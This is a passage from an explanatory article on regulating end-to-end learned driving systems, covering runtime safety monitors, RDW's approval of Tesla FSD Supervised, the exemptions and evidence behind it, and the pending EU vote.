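The whole reduction comes from the detection score, which falls to the best possible value, 1, for all eight failures. These scores are expert judgements, not measurements, and for most of the failures a 1 looks generous. A physics check can reliably reject a 90-degree turn at motorway speed, but a monitor that estimates uncertainty is least dependable in unfamiliar scenes, so it may well miss e-scooters if the network has never encountered them. If the detection score for wrong predictions fell only from 4 to 3, the risk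 number would be 189 instead of 63.

The added parts also remove some single points of failure from the fault tree, since an accident in those cases requires both the network and a check to fail. This helps only to the extent that the two fail for different reasons. Pitale and colleagues acknowledge that the checks also need computing power and may delay the car's response.

### Approval before sale

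In the European Union, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle or system before anyone can sell it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, explains that in the United States, manufacturers certify their own products and the regulator checks them once they are in use. A European authority therefore had to decide in advance whether Tesla's learned driver, supervised by a human, was safe enough for public roads.

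UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for such supervised systems. *ADAS L2 developments*, a June 2026 presentation by RDW's Gouweleeuw and Mostert, gives two reasons why an end-to-end system may not meet all of them. Developers sometimes can't practically hold it to specific limits, and traditional tests assume that repeating a test gives the same result. InterFuser shows why that assumption may fail, since it sometimes merged safely and sometimes crashed from identical starting positions.

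Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law offers a way around this. A manufacturer can apply for exemptions for technology that conflicts with existing rules, provided it explains the conflict and presents tests that show at least equivalent safety. Ford used Article 39 for its hands-free motorway system, so the procedure isn't reserved for end-to-end driving. Tesla asked for five exemptions:

- The car may start manoeuvres by itself on highways, without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, if it can monitor them by camera.
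- It may do the same on other roads.
- A warning about the driver's attention doesn't stop it from starting a manoeuvre.
- It may exceed the limits on sideways acceleration.
- It may sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to match the surrounding traffic.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing (The Next Web, *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised*, 2026). The programme included 4,500 track-test scenarios, more than 13,000 rides with customers and documents on over 400 requirements (Electrek, 2026). RDW stresses that the system assists the driver, who remains responsible.

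According to Gouweleeuw and Mostert, the approval process included an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, assessments of its safety concept and simulation tools, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after approval. RDW also has to assess how software updates affect the exemptions. TechCentral.ie reports that in Europe an authority tests each update before release and can refuse it. Testing each update directly addresses the problem of retraining, but only for the behaviour the tests cover.

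### How strong was the evidence?

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says the authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, spent over 3,000 hours testing, and had its data experts review Tesla's statistics. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system. It says it can't always disclose commercially sensitive information from manufacturers, so outsiders can't fully check its assessment.

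Tesla's own studies, which are public, report no collisions caused by FSD's performance in 793,000 miles of European test driving. By the same calculation as for miles without a death, that record is compatible with up to 3.8 crashes per million miles, about twice the rate of reported crashes for human drivers in the United States. Much of Tesla's other evidence comes from North America, and RDW says the American and European versions of the software aren't comparable.

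RDW reported that by June 2026, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with the system "without any relevant incidents". It didn't define "relevant" in its statement. Even if nobody died, that distance is too short to rule out a death rate 18 times the American average of 2013. It is better evidence about injuries, which are far more common, but only for the software and supervising driver together.

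The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, questioned the approval six days after RDW granted it. *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (ETSC, 2026) says research has found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents more crashes than the AEB and lane-keeping systems that European cars must already have. It also asks whether RDW considered the American investigations of FSD in poor visibility and at red lights. The first point matters most for the choice between learned drivers and safeguards, because a modern Tesla driven by a person also has AEB. Tesla reports fewer collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with AEB, but this comparison, like its AEB figures, does not control for differences in weather and traffic. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that experts consulted by Reuters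 found no evidence in Tesla's study that the system saves lives.

### The speed cap and the European vote

Speeding became one of the main obstacles to EU-wide approval of Tesla's system. Drivers had been able to set it to travel as much as 50% above the speed limit, TechCentral.ie reports, and Sweden's transport administration said the EU shouldn't approve it with any feature that allows speeding. In talks with Germany's transport ministry in September 2026, Tesla agreed to a maximum of 10% above the limit. This cap was an agreement between Tesla and the ministry, not an EU rule, though Germany promised to argue for it in Brussels.

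A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, 24 metres from 55 km/h and 41 metres from 75 km/h. From 75 km/h, it would still be moving at about 45 km/h when it hit the woman 30 metres ahead.

A speed cap is well suited to a simple safeguard. One line of code can compare the car's speed with 1.1 times the limit, and people can verify that line without understanding the network. The code still needs the correct limit, and the car may get it from a camera that can misread signs. Public accounts of the agreement specify the maximum speed, but not whether separate code or the network itself has to enforce it.

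Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because the German ministry considered the old name misleading. The EU committee that decides on the exemptions discussed the system at two meetings without voting. Its next meeting was postponed from 1 to 15 December 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU delays meeting on Tesla’s assisted self-driving system* (2026). At least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, must support approval. Nearly a dozen countries had already followed the Dutch decision, while France opposed the system as it stood.

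The draft agenda lists a "possible vote", and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, also treats a vote as possible but not certain. According to the Dutch road authority, as reported by TechCentral.ie, if the member states reject the system, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and the national approvals based on it end too.

### Rules for driverless cars

Regulation 171 covers only systems that a driver supervises. The United Nations has been preparing a separate regulation for cars that drive themselves. According to DonanımHaber's September 2025 report *Tesla FSD’nin Avrupa’daki tam onayı 2027’ye kadar gecikebilir*, the vote was planned for June 2026 and entry into force for January 2027. The drafts have relied mainly on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and tests, rather than a prescribed software design.

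The United States dropped a proposal for a similar kind of review. Under AV STEP, a voluntary programme proposed by NHTSA, companies would have reported information about their automated vehicles in return for possible exemptions from federal standards. Independent assessors would have examined the vehicles' safety. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026 because it expected few companies to take part, according to Mondaq. An industry group had warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory.

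On the same day, NHTSA proposed to let cars without manual controls do without a brake pedal. Such a car would have to stop within the same distance as any other, measured from the moment its software sends the braking command. This is a sensible test of brakes, but it doesn't cover whether or when the learned driver decides to brake, so a network that sent the command a second too late to avoid the woman at the kerb would still pass.

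### A required layer or a required result?

None of these standards and regulations appears to require a deterministic layer beneath a learned driver. When Tesla calls European rules "deterministic", it means they set fixed limits on the car's behaviour, such as how hard it may turn. A network could stay within those limits without separate code to enforce them, but it is difficult to show that it always will. Article 39 doesn't require such code either, since it asks for equivalent safety. Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe technology-neutral rules as the aim for future regulation of driver assistance.

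The closest thing to a required safeguard is automatic emergency braking (AEB). The EU already requires it, and the American standard, FMVSS No. 127, will require much stronger performance once it takes effect. But that standard tests whether the car stops for a vehicle or a pedestrian, not how its software decides to brake. A manufacturer could pass using a neural network for the whole function, fed by the same cameras as the learned driver.
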